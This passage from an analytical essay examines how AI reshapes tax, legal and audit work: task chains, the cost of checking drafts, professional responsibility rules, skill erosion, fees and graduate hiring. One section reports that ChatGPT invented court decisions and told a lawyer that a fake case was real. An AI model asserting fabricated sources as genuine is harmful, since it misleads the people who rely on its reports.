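| AI does all three steps, with a check after each | 3 × 10 ÷ 0.9 = 33 minutes |
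| AI extracts and drafts, with a check after each, and the junior sorts by hand | 2 × 10 ÷ 0.9 + 5 = 27 minutes |
| AI does all three steps, with one check at the end | 10 ÷ 0.9³ = 14 minutes |

On its own, sorting should stay with the junior, who needs 5 minutes to do it by hand and 11 to have AI do it and check the result. But sorting by hand breaks the chain and adds another check, so the practice saves time overall by giving it to AI. A person can therefore lose a task they do better than AI. Exposure studies would miss this because they rate each task separately.

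The chain is a bad idea if the AI is unreliable. With a success rate of 50% per step, a single check at the end would take 80 minutes on average, because most attempts would fail. In this example, the chain is better than sorting by hand once the success rate passes about 66%. Improving from 55% to 60% would save the junior some time without changing the job, but improving from 64% to 68% would remove sorting from it. Demirer and colleagues expect the same pattern more generally, with long periods in which better AI hardly changes how firms organise work, followed by abrupt reorganisations.

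In the short run, with job boundaries, skills and wages assumed fixed, a firm can chain automated steps together only within existing jobs. In the long run, it can combine several jobs into one. Each handover between workers takes time, so a firm that automates most of the steps may prefer to hire one person, perhaps with less skill, to oversee the whole chain.

To test the theory, Demirer and colleagues combined the 2023 human exposure ratings with records of Claude use, and had a GPT model put each occupation's tasks in order. Steps done with AI tended to be adjacent. Among occupations with the same share of exposed steps, AI did less of the work where those steps were scattered. When similar steps appeared in different occupations, people were more likely to use AI for them in the occupations where they also used it for the neighbouring steps.

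This is rare evidence about language models in use, and it supports the idea that a task's position in the sequence matters. However, the order of the tasks came from a model, not from watching people work. Neighbouring tasks are also often alike, which could explain why AI use clusters. Comparing similar steps across occupations partly addresses this, but workers who like using AI might still use it for several neighbouring tasks without linking them in a chain.

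### Where the predictions conflict

The tax practice could automate different tasks in its three kinds of job. The table applies each mechanism separately.

| What software takes over | Expertise | Bottlenecks | Bundles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entering transactions, from the juniors | Juniors' pay rises and fewer people qualify | Juniors spend more time on returns, which improve | Probably weak, so the job narrows |
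| Preparing returns, from the juniors | Pay falls and more people qualify | Juniors explain tax bills better, and pay may rise | Strong if explaining a return requires having prepared it |
| Looking up treaty rules, from the partner | Pay rises if applying the rules is harder than finding them | The partner spends more time on the client's facts | Strong, so the partner stays and uses the software |

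The mechanisms have largely the same implications for the partner, because she keeps the hardest tasks, extra time helps her do them, and the practice can't easily separate them. Their implications conflict for the junior who no longer prepares returns.

Suppose this junior now chases missing receipts and explains tax bills. Both tasks are essential, since a return can't be right without the receipts and an upset client may leave. In the bottleneck model, more time for these tasks improves the whole service and makes the junior more valuable. In the expertise model, the junior's pay falls because the administrator or almost any patient person could now do the job.

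Both could be true, because a task's value to the firm is different from the pay of the person who does it. If many people can explain a tax bill well, the practice can keep most of the benefit of better explanations and pay the going rate for them. Autor asks in his lecture whether it is correct to equate bottlenecks with rising scarcity, and in this case it isn't. The bottleneck model explains this junior's pay better only if explaining tax bills well is a scarce skill, which it may be when the client is angry and the bill is large.

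If preparing tax returns and explaining them form a strong bundle, the junior keeps doing both, with software helping to prepare the returns. Someone who hasn't worked through the figures can't answer the client's follow-up questions. The junior's pay then depends on how much of the gain from faster work goes to them, and the entry requirements don't change.

The models' predictions about the number of juniors also conflict. If juniors lose only data entry, the expertise model implies fewer and better-paid juniors compared with other jobs. The bottleneck model allows for more juniors if better returns attract enough new clients. Gans's model of job boundaries allows for no juniors at all, because the partner may find it less work to run the software herself than to read a junior's file. Chains of automated tasks make this more likely if software can turn a client's papers into a finished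 schedule with one check, since the partner could do that check while preparing to advise the client.

The juniors' own work could also come to require more or less expertise, depending on who handles the entries that the software can't classify. If the partner gives those entries to the juniors, they do fewer easy cases and more difficult ones, and the practice needs better-trained people. If the partner handles them instead, the juniors' job becomes easier to enter. The partner's decision therefore determines which prediction of the expertise model applies, even though the software is the same.

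### Evidence that would separate the mechanisms

Researchers can't tell from payroll data alone which mechanism is at work. Higher pay for juniors would fit both the expertise and the bottleneck mechanisms. Fewer juniors would fit the expertise mechanism, a weak bundle with little new demand, or a partner who has absorbed their work. Gans wants researchers to add time-use records from before and after automation, quality measures for the remaining tasks, job advertisements for new specialist roles, and workers' own reports of how intense their work is.

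Researchers could test how automation changes the expertise a job requires by comparing firms that automate different parts of that job. If some practices automate data entry and others automate the preparation of returns, juniors' qualifications and pay should rise at the practices that automate data entry and fall at the others. Researchers would also have to track individual workers, because average pay can rise when weaker workers leave.

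A randomised trial could test the bottleneck mechanism. Half the juniors would get software for data entry, and everyone would keep the same number of clients. Experts who didn't know which juniors had the software would grade the tasks it doesn't do. If the juniors with the software did those tasks no better than the others, the freed time would not be raising quality. The Taobao experiment came close to this design, and ratings rose slightly for the chats that workers still handled themselves, though the workers' bonus may explain part of the gain.

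To measure the strength of a bundle, a firm could randomly assign some cases to one person throughout and split others between a person and the software. The extra time and errors in the split cases would show how much is lost by separating the tasks. Repeating the trial with newer software would show whether the bundle is weakening. Adoption dates would help test the theories of chains and O-ring production, since under both, firms can automate several tasks at once after a long period of little change.

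Autor and Thompson have by far the most data on pay and employment, but their results come from four decades in which computers followed explicit rules. In accounting, the tasks with explicit rules were mostly the easy ones. Language models can also research a point of law or draft an opinion, so they may automate expert tasks in jobs whose easy tasks were automated earlier. Autor and Thompson's model, in which automation starts with the least expert tasks and works upwards, would then have the order wrong, although they note that its general structure allows any order.

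According to The Scaffold's *The Work That Remains*, an early calculation by Anthropic in January 2026 suggests that removing the tasks people use Claude for would leave work that requires less education on average. Technical writers, for example, would lose the task of analysing developments to decide what needs revising, which is associated with 18.7 years of education, but would still draw sketches, which is associated with 13.6 years. The Scaffold reports the finding second-hand and sells assessments of how AI affects jobs. The calculation also counts a task as removed if people use Claude for it enough, although they often still do part of the task themselves.

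Evidence on pay since language models came into use is still limited. *Salarymen, specialists, and small businesses*, by Noahpinion, quotes a 2026 study of Denmark by Humlum and Vestergaard. Two years after ChatGPT appeared, most employers in exposed occupations had adopted chatbots and reorganised tasks around them, but average earnings and recorded hours had changed by less than 2%. This is consistent with strong bundles, in which AI helps people within their existing jobs, but also with the long quiet period that Demirer and colleagues expect before firms reorganise. The Danish results also end before AI agents that can carry out a chain of steps came into wide use.

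## Checking, responsibility and the upkeep of skill

Whichever tasks a firm gives to software, someone still has to decide whether a draft can go to the client and answer for it if it is wrong. Suppose the software at a tax practice drafts a reply to a sole trader who was in Spain until March. The draft gives her filing deadline and concludes that she owes tax only at home.

The partner first looks for facts the trader didn't mention. She asks whether the trader kept a flat in Spain, because under many tax treaties a permanent home helps decide which country treats a person as resident. She then checks the draft against the treaty and the trader's file. If the trader has a permanent home in both countries, that test doesn't determine residence, and the partner has to judge which one the trader has closer ties to. She explains to the trader what the result will cost and what would change it.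 The practice then issues the advice in its own name, so it may have to pay if the advice is wrong.

Software can help with everything except that last responsibility. A model can list questions to ask about Spain, for instance, and may include one the partner forgot. But someone has to notice when the list is incomplete, so the reviewer's knowledge of the subject limits the quality of the review.

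### When checking costs less than doing the work

A machine's draft is worth using if getting it, checking it and dealing with its errors costs less than doing the work by hand:

g + v + c × r + m × L < w + h × L

Here g is the time it takes to get a draft and v is the time it takes to check it. A share c of drafts contain an error that the reviewer catches and takes time r to repair. A share m contain an error that the reviewer misses, which later causes a loss L. For work done by hand, w is the time it takes and h is the share that goes out with an error.

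The table applies this to two invented cases, with times in minutes. For deadline replies, the software gets one in 20 wrong. The junior catches nine in ten of these errors and repairs each in 10 minutes, and each missed error loses 200 minutes. A junior working alone gets one in 200 wrong. For advice on a tax treaty, the software gets one draft in five wrong, a repair takes an hour, and each missed error loses 50 hours. A quick check catches three quarters of the errors and a full check catches nine tenths. A partner working alone gets one case in 50 wrong.

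| | Deadline reply | Treaty advice, quick check | Treaty advice, full check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Getting the draft | 1 | 5 | 5 |
| Checking it | 2 | 40 | 70 |
| Average cost of repairs | 0.5 | 9 | 11 |
| Average cost of missed errors | 1 | 150 | 60 |
| Total with software | 4.5 | 204 | 146 |
| Total by hand, including missed errors | 11 | 180 | 180 |

The partner would do better to write the treaty advice herself than to check a draft quickly, even though the quick check takes only a third as long. Another 30 minutes of checking makes the draft worth using because fewer errors get through. A firm that counts only the hours spent on each case would choose the quick check.

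Omissions take more work to find than other errors. A lawyer can confirm in a minute that a cited case exists, but has to read it to confirm that it supports the argument. The lawyer may have to repeat the research to confirm that the draft omits no important case.

### Why people miss rare errors

In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described a similar problem in factories and aircraft. Designers automate whatever they can and leave the operator to watch the machine and take over when it fails. But Bainbridge cited research showing that after about half an hour, even a highly motivated person can't keep paying attention to a display on which little changes. Operators who rarely run the plant by hand also lose the skill they need to take over, which they usually have to do when the plant is behaving strangely.

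An accountant who reads drafts is more active than an operator watching dials, so the half-hour limit doesn't carry over directly. But the accountant is probably still more likely to miss mistakes when they are rare. Suppose software gets 100 of 1,000 drafts wrong and the reviewer catches 90 of them. A better version gets only 20 wrong, but the reviewer has come to trust it and catches 10. In both cases, ten wrong drafts reach clients.

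People also accept wrong answers that they could have avoided on their own. The 2023 trial at Boston Consulting Group included a task designed so that GPT-4 would tend to get it wrong. Consultants had to combine spreadsheet figures with interview notes. About 84% of those without AI reached the right answer, compared with 60% to 70% of those with it. Current models would probably solve that task, but consultants will still meet cases where the model gives a wrong answer that reads well.

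Changing how reviewers see the machine's answer can help them catch its errors. In *To Trust or to Think* (2021), Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos tested designs that made people think before accepting AI advice, for example by having them decide for themselves first. People followed wrong advice less often than when the advice came with an explanation, but they liked the most effective designs least. It is also hard for a firm to tell what share of errors its reviewers miss. To measure this, it could plant a few known errors among its drafts, as some airport scanners do with false images of weapons, and count how many the reviewers find.

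### Rules that keep a person responsible

Nearly every US state has adopted some form of the American Bar Association's model rules of professional conduct. These rules require lawyers to be competent, supervise junior lawyers, and make reasonable efforts to ensure that help from non-lawyers meets the lawyer's own obligations. The association's Formal Opinion 512 (2024) applies these duties to generative AI. Under the opinion, how much a lawyer has to verify depends on the tool and the task, but a lawyer may not hand over professional judgement to the tool.

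States also bar unlicensed people from practising law, and each state defines what that includes. A company may therefore break the law if its chatbot advises a member of the public on their own case, but a law firm can use the same chatbot if a lawyer reviews the answer.

The rules on who may give legal advice are looser in England and Wales. The Legal Services Act 2007 reserves six activities for authorised people, including conducting litigation and speaking for a client in court. General legal advice is not one of them, so a business can sell it without a solicitor. In 2025 the Solicitors Regulation Authority authorised Garfield.Law, a firm that uses AI to help businesses recover small debts through the courts. Named solicitors remain accountable for what the system produces. The regulator noted that the system would not propose case law, where invented material is a particular risk.

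Auditors have less room to delegate because investors and lenders rely on their opinion of a company's accounts. When a firm carries out an audit, the UK's Companies Act 2006 requires a senior auditor to sign the report in their own name. *Generative and Agentic AI Guidance* (2026), published by the UK's audit regulator, the Financial Reporting Council, sets out three risks: an AI tool's output may be deficient, staff may misuse a sound output, or the method may not comply with auditing standards. It discusses safeguards including system design, certification, staff training and human involvement.

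The FRC says the firm and the partner in charge of the audit "retain full responsibility for audit quality". Two existing standards impose this responsibility, one covering the firm's quality controls and the other the individual audit. In its announcement, *Innovative new guidance supports audit firm adoption of emerging AI technologies* (2026), the regulator leaves the amount of checking to professional judgement, depending on the tool and its use. Its worked examples include summarising board minutes and reviewing contracts to test whether a company has recorded its revenue correctly. A mistake in the contract review could directly cause a wrong figure in the accounts, so the review would usually warrant more checking than the summary.

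The law firm DAC Beachcroft reads the guidance as leaving auditors' duties under regulation and common law unchanged, and recommends that firms document how they approve and monitor tools. Accountants outside audit may soon have similar guidance. *AI-related risks in audit*, published by the professional body ACCA, reports that the UK's accountancy bodies released a draft statement on the ethical use of AI for consultation in June 2026.

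Under all these rules a client or court knows whom to hold responsible, but the person who signs may not have enough time to check. If the practice expects its partner to approve 90 drafts in an afternoon, she will be responsible for errors she had little chance of finding. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls a person in this position a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash. A regulator could look for this problem by comparing the number of approvals with the hours available for them.

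### Invented citations and a refunded report

The best-known court sanction for unchecked AI output came in *Mata v. Avianca*, in which a passenger sued an airline over an injury. His lawyers filed a brief citing several court decisions that ChatGPT had invented. One of the lawyers had asked ChatGPT whether a case was real, and it had answered that it was. In June 2023 Judge P. Kevin Castel, of the federal court in Manhattan, ordered two lawyers and their firm to pay $5,000. His opinion accepts that lawyers may use reliable AI tools. He penalised these lawyers for failing to check the citations and for standing by them after the airline's lawyers and the court had questioned whether the cases existed.

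Looking the cases up in a legal database would have taken minutes, so the time needed for checking can't explain this error. Experience doesn't prevent such errors either. Midwest Frontier AI's *Does AI Erode Legal Reasoning* mentions a US government lawyer with a 30-year career who resigned in 2026 after reportedly using AI to catch up on a filing, and a Colorado lawyer who was temporarily suspended after blaming an intern for his use of AI. Midwest Frontier AI sells advice on AI to law firms, but its point that lawyers often turn to AI when they are short of time fits both the government lawyer's case and the research on fatigue below.

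Consultants have made similar mistakes. In October 2025 the Associated Press reported that Deloitte would refund part of its A$440,000 fee for a report to the Australian government. The report reviewed the computer system that penalises people on welfare for missing their obligations. Chris Rudge, a researcher at the University of Sydney, noticed references to works that did not exist and an invented quotation from a court judgment. Deloitte removed them in a corrected version and disclosed that its team had used a language model. The government department said the report's substance and recommendations had not changed.

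An outside reader found these errors because he knew the field and recognised that some of the cited works were unlikely to exist. Tax clients who receive private advice usually have no outside expert reading it.

### Whether using AI weakens skill

Reviewers need the skill to do the work they check, and they may lose it or never acquire it if software does most of that work. Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026) tested this with three randomised trials of people recruited online, reported in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*. Some participants could use GPT-5 for a first set of problems, and others worked alone. The researchers then removed the AI without warning and gave everyone the same three further problems. Participants could skip a problem, and a wrong answer carried no penalty.

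| Trial | Solved after using AI | Solved without earlier AI | Skipped after using AI | Skipped without earlier AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions, 305 people | 57% | 74% | 20% | 11% |
| Fractions again, 585 people | 71% | 77% | 10% | 7% |
| Reading, 168 people | 76% | 89% | 8% | 1% |

The gap measured in the first trial is probably too large. Liu and colleagues excluded people who solved fewer than three of the first 12 problems, but weak participants with AI could pass by copying its answers. The exclusions removed 26% of the group that worked alone and only 3% of the AI group. The second trial fixed this by testing participants before the AI became available. The gap in solved problems shrank to six percentage points, and the difference in skipping could be due to chance. The evidence that people solve fewer problems without the AI is therefore stronger than the evidence that they give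 up more often.

In the second trial, 61% of the AI group said they had mainly asked for answers, and they later solved 65% of the problems. Those who had asked for hints or clarification solved 76%, about the same as the people who had worked alone. The groups had done about equally well on the test beforehand, but people chose how to use the AI, so more motivated people may have asked for hints. All three trials lasted about a quarter of an hour and tested people immediately afterwards, so they can't show whether the effect lasts until the next day or builds up over years of work.

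In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) studied a task closer to professional work. They asked 52 software developers, most of them junior, to write two features using a programming library they didn't know. Half could use an AI assistant that would write the code on request. The developers knew a quiz would follow, but the researchers encouraged them to work as fast as possible.

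Anthropic reports that the AI group averaged 50% on the quiz and the unaided group 67%. The difference is 17 percentage points, or about a quarter of the unaided group's score, although Anthropic describes it as 17% lower. The AI group finished about two minutes sooner, but that difference could be due to chance. The largest gap in scores was in debugging, or finding out what is wrong with a piece of code, which people also have to do when they check a machine's work.

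Again, developers who relied heavily on the AI tended to score low. Four who delegated the whole task were the fastest and averaged 39% on the quiz. Four who relied on the AI to find and fix their mistakes were slower and averaged 24%. Seven who asked only about concepts averaged 65% and were nearly as fast as those who delegated everything. Two who generated the code and then asked questions about it averaged 86%. These groups are tiny and the developers chose their own methods, so the figures suggest how to use AI but don't prove that one method is better.

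The only one of these trials to test legal reasoning had the opposite result. In *Artificial Intelligence and Human Legal Reasoning* (April 2026), Bednar, Cleveland, Erbsen and Schwarcz tested about 100 second- and third-year students at the University of Minnesota Law School on restrictions that stay attached to goods after a sale, a topic few of them would have known well. Each student did four tasks.

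1. Read five sources and write a memo setting out the legal rule, in up to 75 minutes. A randomly chosen half used Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro.
2. Answer six multiple-choice questions in ten minutes, without AI or the sources.
3. Apply the rule to a client's situation in a second memo, in up to 60 minutes without AI.
4. Revise the second memo in 20 minutes. Everyone used Gemini.

According to the University of Minnesota Law School's *Research Insights*, students who used AI finished their first memos sooner and wrote them 50% to 70% better. They then did no worse on multiple-choice questions testing their understanding of the material and wrote better second memos, although the researchers had predicted that they would do worse without AI.

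Schwarcz explains the second result in an interview, the American Arbitration Association's *Can AI Make Lawyers Better*. When the researchers accounted for the quality of the first memo, the AI group's advantage on the second disappeared, so he concludes that AI had helped students understand the law. But as Midwest Frontier AI points out, students could consult their first memo while writing the second, so the AI group may just have had better notes. The multiple-choice questions are a cleaner test of understanding because students answered them from memory. The answers showed no harm from AI use, but six questions could easily miss a small effect in either direction.

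A reader commenting on Leiter Reports' *Does AI degrade human comprehension and reasoning* (2026) argues that 75 minutes was too short for the unaided students to absorb the sources. One of the researchers replied that the packet had only 12 pages, that a pilot had shown the limit to be adequate, and that this group used 69 minutes on average. An average so close to the limit could also mean that many students ran out of time. If so, the trial shows that AI helps people learn from documents when they are in a hurry, as people in law firms often are.

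In the final task, weaker memos improved and stronger ones got slightly worse. Schwarcz suspects that tired students let Gemini blur careful wording. Part of the change may be chance, because a memo that got a lucky high grade the first time tends to score lower the next. No group revised without AI, so the trial can't separate the two explanations. Law360's *In Study, AI Helped Law Students Without Hurting Reasoning* reports that the researchers advise limiting the use of AI when tired or close to a deadline.

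The three studies probably had different results because their participants used AI differently. The Minnesota researchers told students to read the sources, check Gemini's memo against them and ask follow-up questions. Most people in the second fractions trial just asked for the answer. In a practice, a junior who uses software to understand a treaty before advising on it would be closer to the Minnesota students, while one who forwards the software's replies would be closer to the people who just asked for the answer.

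There is much less evidence on skill over months or years. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied experienced doctors in Poland who examine the bowel for growths that can become cancerous. After their clinics introduced AI for some examinations, the doctors found such a growth in 22% of the examinations they did without AI, down from 28% before. The researchers did not assign the AI at random, so changes in patients or workload could explain some of the fall. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) finds that newer groups of learners practise in a style consistent with AI help, but its tests don't establish that AI caused the difference. No comparable study follows lawyers or accountants.

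### Training juniors without routine queries

Professional firms have long trained juniors by giving them the easy work. If two juniors share the practice's 90 routine queries a week, each answers about 2,000 a year. They learn what a normal case looks like, which helps them notice when a client's figures are odd. The clients' fees cover the cost of this training. If software answers the queries and the juniors check a tenth of them, each junior sees about 200 a year, with the software's answer already attached.

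Bainbridge warned in 1983 that later supervisors of automated plants would lack the experience of the first, who had learned by running the plants manually. Today's partners similarly learned tax before software could draft the advice. A firm may not notice the loss of this experience until it needs new partners, and by then it may also have hired fewer juniors.

Juniors could practise on simulated queries instead of real ones. LLRX's *All In* (2026), an article on AI in law teaching, cites proposals for bots that set hypothetical cases, ask questions and give feedback. A practice could build such cases from old files, with the names removed, and include rare problems that a junior might otherwise wait years to see. It could also plant errors in drafts so that juniors practise the checking they will later do. The experiment with mathematics tutors supports part of this idea, since novices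 improved after training on know-how that models had extracted from experts. Nobody has yet shown that simulated cases alone can produce a competent tax adviser.

Researchers have tested AI tutoring more directly, though mostly on school and university subjects. Liu and colleagues cite an experiment by Bastani and colleagues (2025) with nearly a thousand high-school students in Turkey. Students who practised mathematics with an ordinary GPT-4 chatbot solved 48% more practice problems than those without AI, but scored 17% lower on a later exam taken without AI. A version that gave hints designed by teachers raised practice scores by 127% and largely removed the harm on the exam, but students learned only about as much as they would have without AI.

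In the Stanford study of contract law questions, professors preferred AI answers to their colleagues', but the researchers did not measure whether students learned more from the AI answers. In an April 2026 survey of more than 1,800 law students (Thomson Reuters Institute, 2026), almost six in ten already used AI for academic work several times a week, and about a third said their school did not teach the AI skills they would need.

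Firms can also redesign the junior job. Schwarcz bans AI for his first-year law students because he thinks they need to learn to question arguments before they can question AI output, but he would train students to use AI in their second and third years. He admits that he has no data on long-term skill to support this. The Minnesota trial is the nearest test, and it fits his view in one respect, since its participants had already finished at least a year of law school.

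At the tax practice, the partner could have juniors answer one routine query in five by hand before they see the software's draft. That is 18 queries a week, or three hours at ten minutes each. Comparing the two answers would show the juniors what they had missed and the partner how often the software is wrong. IBM's human resources department has gone further by training entry-level staff for the complex questions its assistant can't answer. These arrangements are plausible, but nobody has run a trial that follows juniors under different arrangements long enough to see who becomes a good adviser. A large firm could start one by varying the share of work new recruits do by hand and testing them each year without AI.

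## Fees, client demand and hiring

When AI halves the time a case takes, a firm may have less work for its staff, the same amount, or more. That depends on how much of the saving the firm passes on to clients, and on how many more cases clients bring once advice is cheaper. If there is less work, the firm can dismiss people or hire fewer, and these choices appear in different statistics.

### How much more advice clients buy

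Demand elasticity, written ε, is the percentage rise in the quantity bought when the price falls by one percent. If ε is the same at every price, halving the price multiplies the number of cases by 2^ε. Each case takes half as long as before, so total hours change by a factor of

0.5 × 2^ε

Suppose a tax practice prepares 100 complicated returns a year at $1,000 each. Each return takes ten hours, for a total of 1,000. AI cuts the work to five hours per return, and the practice cuts the fee to $500. If the price elasticity of demand (ε) is 0.5, clients bring 141 returns and total hours fall by 29%. If ε is 1, they bring 200 and total hours don't change. If ε is 1.5, they bring 283 and total hours rise by 41%. The practice still earns $100 an hour, so its revenue changes by the same percentages.

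The price elasticity of demand, ε, probably varies a lot between services. Most people need only one tax return a year and a company needs only one annual audit, so lower prices create little extra work. Clients have more choice about whether to pay for tax planning or have a lawyer read a contract before they sign it, so lower prices may increase demand for these services more.

A single practice also faces a higher ε than the whole profession, because a lower fee attracts clients from its competitors. If every practice cuts its fees together, none gains clients from the others, and total hours grow only if people buy more advice.

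### Who keeps the saving

Under hourly billing, the fee falls when the hours do. Law360 Canada's *Small Law AI Use Isn't Translating Into Revenue, Report Says* quotes an example from Clio, which sells software to law firms. If a task takes one hour instead of five and the rate stays the same, the client gets an 80% discount. To earn the old fee, the firm would have to charge five times as much per hour. LawNext's *Legal tech spending surges 9.7% as firms race to integrate AI* (2026) quotes analysts at Thomson Reuters who think clients are not ready to pay $2,000 an hour for an associate, or junior lawyer, even for work that once took ten hours.

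When AI saves a little time, firms can make up the lost fees with ordinary rate rises. Thomson Reuters' *2026 Report on the State of the US Legal Market*, which covers 184 US law firms, found that the average firm's rates rose by 7.3% in 2025. With that rise, a firm earns the same fee for a case that takes 6.8% fewer hours. To keep its fee after the 32% time saving that students achieved on a contract in the 2023 legal trial, it would have to raise its rates by 47%. Thomson Reuters found that firm leaders were worried about proving they were still worth their existing rates, and were not using AI to justify higher ones.

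Billable hours at the average US law firm rose by 1.9% in 2025 and profits by 13.0%, which Thomson Reuters attributes largely to trade wars and changes in regulation. Hours per case may have fallen at the same time, but total hours don't measure this. Clients also moved work to firms that in many cases charged 40% less, so they paid less per hour on average even though the average firm raised its rates. This shows that clients respond to price when they choose a firm, but not that they would buy more legal work overall if all firms charged less.

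Clio's *2026 Legal Trends Report* (2026) also shows no fall in billable work. Lawyers who use Clio's software recorded 39% of their day as billable in 2025, and the company projects 42% for 2026, about 14 more minutes in an eight-hour day. AI may be reducing unbilled administration, or software may be recording time more completely. The share had been rising since 2016, when it was 28%, so AI can't explain most of the increase. Clio also reports that firms using its AI earn 8.1% more per responsible lawyer than comparable firms without it, but Clio sells the tool, and growing firms may be more willing to buy it.

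With a fixed fee, the firm keeps the whole saving until a client or a competitor makes it lower the fee. Legal Futures' *Inside the UK & Ireland Legal Insights Report 2026* (2026), a sponsored article, reports that British and Irish law firms charge fixed fees for 53% of matters and bill 32% by the hour. If AI halves the hours per case, clients who still pay the old price have no reason to bring more work, so total hours also fall by half, whatever ε is. The table shows how the same halving changes total hours if the firm passes on all, some or none of the saving.

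| ε | Fee falls by half | Fee falls by 20% | Fee stays the same |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | −29% | −44% | −50% |
| 1 | No change | −38% | −50% |
| 1.5 | +41% | −30% | −50% |

After a 20% cut in the fee, ε would have to be about 3.1 for the staff to stay as busy as before.

A firm may choose the smaller fee cut even when clients respond strongly to price. Suppose an hour of staff time costs the tax practice $60, so it earns a profit of $40,000 a year on its 100 complicated returns. If ε is 1.5, cutting the fee to $500 raises this profit to about $57,000, but cutting it only to $800 raises it to about $70,000. The partner earns more at the higher fee, but the staff have 30% less work than before. Competitors may eventually force the fee down to $500 and bring in more clients, but by then the practice may have let juniors go or stopped recruiting them.

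In Clio's *Small Law Firms Lag Larger Peers on Using AI to Grow Revenue*, 86% of solo practitioners and 78% of small firms had made no pricing changes in response to AI, compared with 46% of the largest firms. A solo lawyer who still bills by the hour passes the savings from AI on to clients, while one who charges the same fixed fee as before keeps them. Larger firms complain that when they propose a new kind of fee, clients' purchasing departments convert it back to an hourly rate, according to LawNext.

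### What clients are demanding

Large clients have started to ask law firms for a share of the savings from AI. Legal Futures' *Law firms must share AI savings with clients, warn GCs* (2026) covers a London event in November 2026 where senior in-house lawyers at the caterer Compass Group, Lloyds Banking Group and News UK made this demand. James Kachel of Compass said the company's legal costs for acquisitions had not fallen far enough, although its law firms had invested heavily in AI. Fiona Day of Lloyds asks firms whether they use AI and what it saves. She questioned how clients could justify paying £500 an hour for junior lawyers to do work that AI could do for a fraction of the cost. The panel still expected to pay well for specialist advice, so the pressure is mainly on the price of juniors' time.

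Wall Street banks are making similar demands. Citigroup's global head of legal, Adam Meshel, told the Financial Times that he expects a significantly lower cost per transaction if AI reduces the hours on a matter, as quoted in Marginal Revolution's *And it begins…(a good start…)* (2026). LawFuel's *Big Law Firms Have Been Keeping the AI Savings* (2026) reports that Citigroup now asks firms bidding for its work to explain their AI savings, and that Morgan Stanley is moving much of its outside legal work to competitive bidding and alternatives to hourly fees. HCAMag's *AI is threatening to disrupt this profession's pay* reports that Goldman Sachs has asked firms how much time AI saves them and expects to share in the savings. Bidding probably puts more pressure on fees than disclosure does, because a firm that keeps its savings can lose the work to one that passes them on.

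In-house lawyers in Sweden want law firms' bills to reflect savings from AI, but the firms' hourly rates are still rising (Colliander, 2026, *Kunderna vill ha AI-rabatt*). *Konsulter blir överflödiga när bolag tar hem arbetet* (Stenlund, 2026) describes companies that press consultancies for lower prices and smaller teams, and use AI to do some of the work themselves. The Irish Times' *Consultants head for a showdown with their own clients* (2026) lists Accenture and the Big Four accounting firms (Deloitte, EY, KPMG and PwC) among those under pressure.

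Claims by clients and law firms about how much AI saves are mostly opening positions in fee negotiations. A bank's legal department has as much reason to exaggerate the savings as a law firm has to play them down, and few of the resulting fees are public.

One exception is the fee that KPMG International, the umbrella organisation of the KPMG network, pays for its own audit. The Irish Times' *KPMG pressed its auditor to pass on AI cost savings* (2026) reports that KPMG told its auditor, Grant Thornton UK, to pass on savings from AI and threatened to find another firm. KPMG also argued that its books were fairly simple and that Grant Thornton knew them well after several years. KPMG's accounts show that the fee fell 14%, from $416,000 in 2024 to $357,000 in 2025.

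Other companies have not had the same success. Average audit fees rose in all but one of the European countries covered by a survey published in November 2025. Asked about its own pricing, KPMG said that AI costs money to develop and run, and that its main effect on audits would probably be better quality. Both claims could be true. If auditors use the time they save to test more transactions, neither the hours nor the fee has to fall.

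### Unmet demand and clients who ask a model

Many people who could use professional advice don't buy it. Some debtors in Los Angeles who never respond to a lawsuit, for instance, might have a defence that a lawyer would find. Stanford law professor David Freeman Engstrom thinks AI may create new legal business from unmet needs, according to Stanford Law School's *AI Threatens Big Law’s Talent Pipeline* (2026).

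A small fee cut may not attract people with small claims. Someone who is owed $2,000 won't pay a lawyer $3,000 or even $2,400 to recover it, but might pay $800. In a market full of such claims, the price elasticity of demand (ε) would be close to zero for the first 20% off the fee and then rise sharply. Firms that cut fees slowly might therefore conclude that cheaper advice attracts nobody before they have cut fees enough to attract these clients.

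Some of these people now ask a model, and so do some who used to pay for advice. In Clio's 2026 figures, 24% of US adults had already used AI to answer a legal question, and another 40% would consider it. The figures also show that 46% of the consumers surveyed would consult AI before contacting a lawyer, but not how many would otherwise have hired a lawyer. Clio gains if lawyers think they need new software to keep up with their clients. However, heavy use of Claude for tax questions just before the US filing deadline also suggests that self-service is common.

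Clients who stop asking can cancel out the effect of a lower price. If a share k of cases never reaches the firm because clients handle them with a model, total hours change by a factor of

0.5 × 2^ε × (1 − k)

If the price elasticity of demand (ε) is 1.2, halving the fee would raise total hours by 15%. If clients also handled a fifth of the cases themselves, total hours would instead fall 8% below their original level.

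Self-service can also bring in work. Suppose 30 people ask a chatbot a tax question instead of paying a tax practice for a ten-minute answer. The practice loses five hours of work. If five other people learn from the chatbot that they have a problem, and each comes to the practice for an hour of advice, it gains five hours. Total hours don't change, but work moves from the juniors, who answered the simple questions, to the partner, who handles the difficult ones. The practice might then need fewer juniors even though demand for its services hasn't fallen.

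### From fewer hours to fewer recruits

A firm with less work usually finds it easier to hire fewer people than to dismiss staff. Suppose a firm has 1,000 staff, of whom 150 leave every year, and it normally replaces them all. If AI cuts the hours it needs by 5%, it can hire 100 people instead of 150 and dismiss nobody. The 5% fall in work therefore cuts recruitment by a third, and most of the people it doesn't hire are likely to be young.

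A firm may also need fewer recruits when AI has no effect on its work. If only 100 people leave because other employers are not hiring, the firm again needs 100 recruits instead of 150. AI and lower turnover may both be reducing recruitment at the Big Four. Ward-Brennan (2026), in *How AI is forcing the Big Four to rethink graduate training*, attributes reported cuts in their graduate intakes to AI and a weak economy, and notes that graduates are slower to leave after training.

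The City AM article *Big Four slash graduate jobs as AI takes on entry level work* reports that KPMG cut its British graduate intake from 1,399 to 942, a fall of about a third, although the article puts the largest cut at 29%. Deloitte's intake fell by 18%, EY's by 11% and PwC's by 6%. The article mentions AI, but also a slump in consulting after the pandemic and partners who want to protect their own pay.

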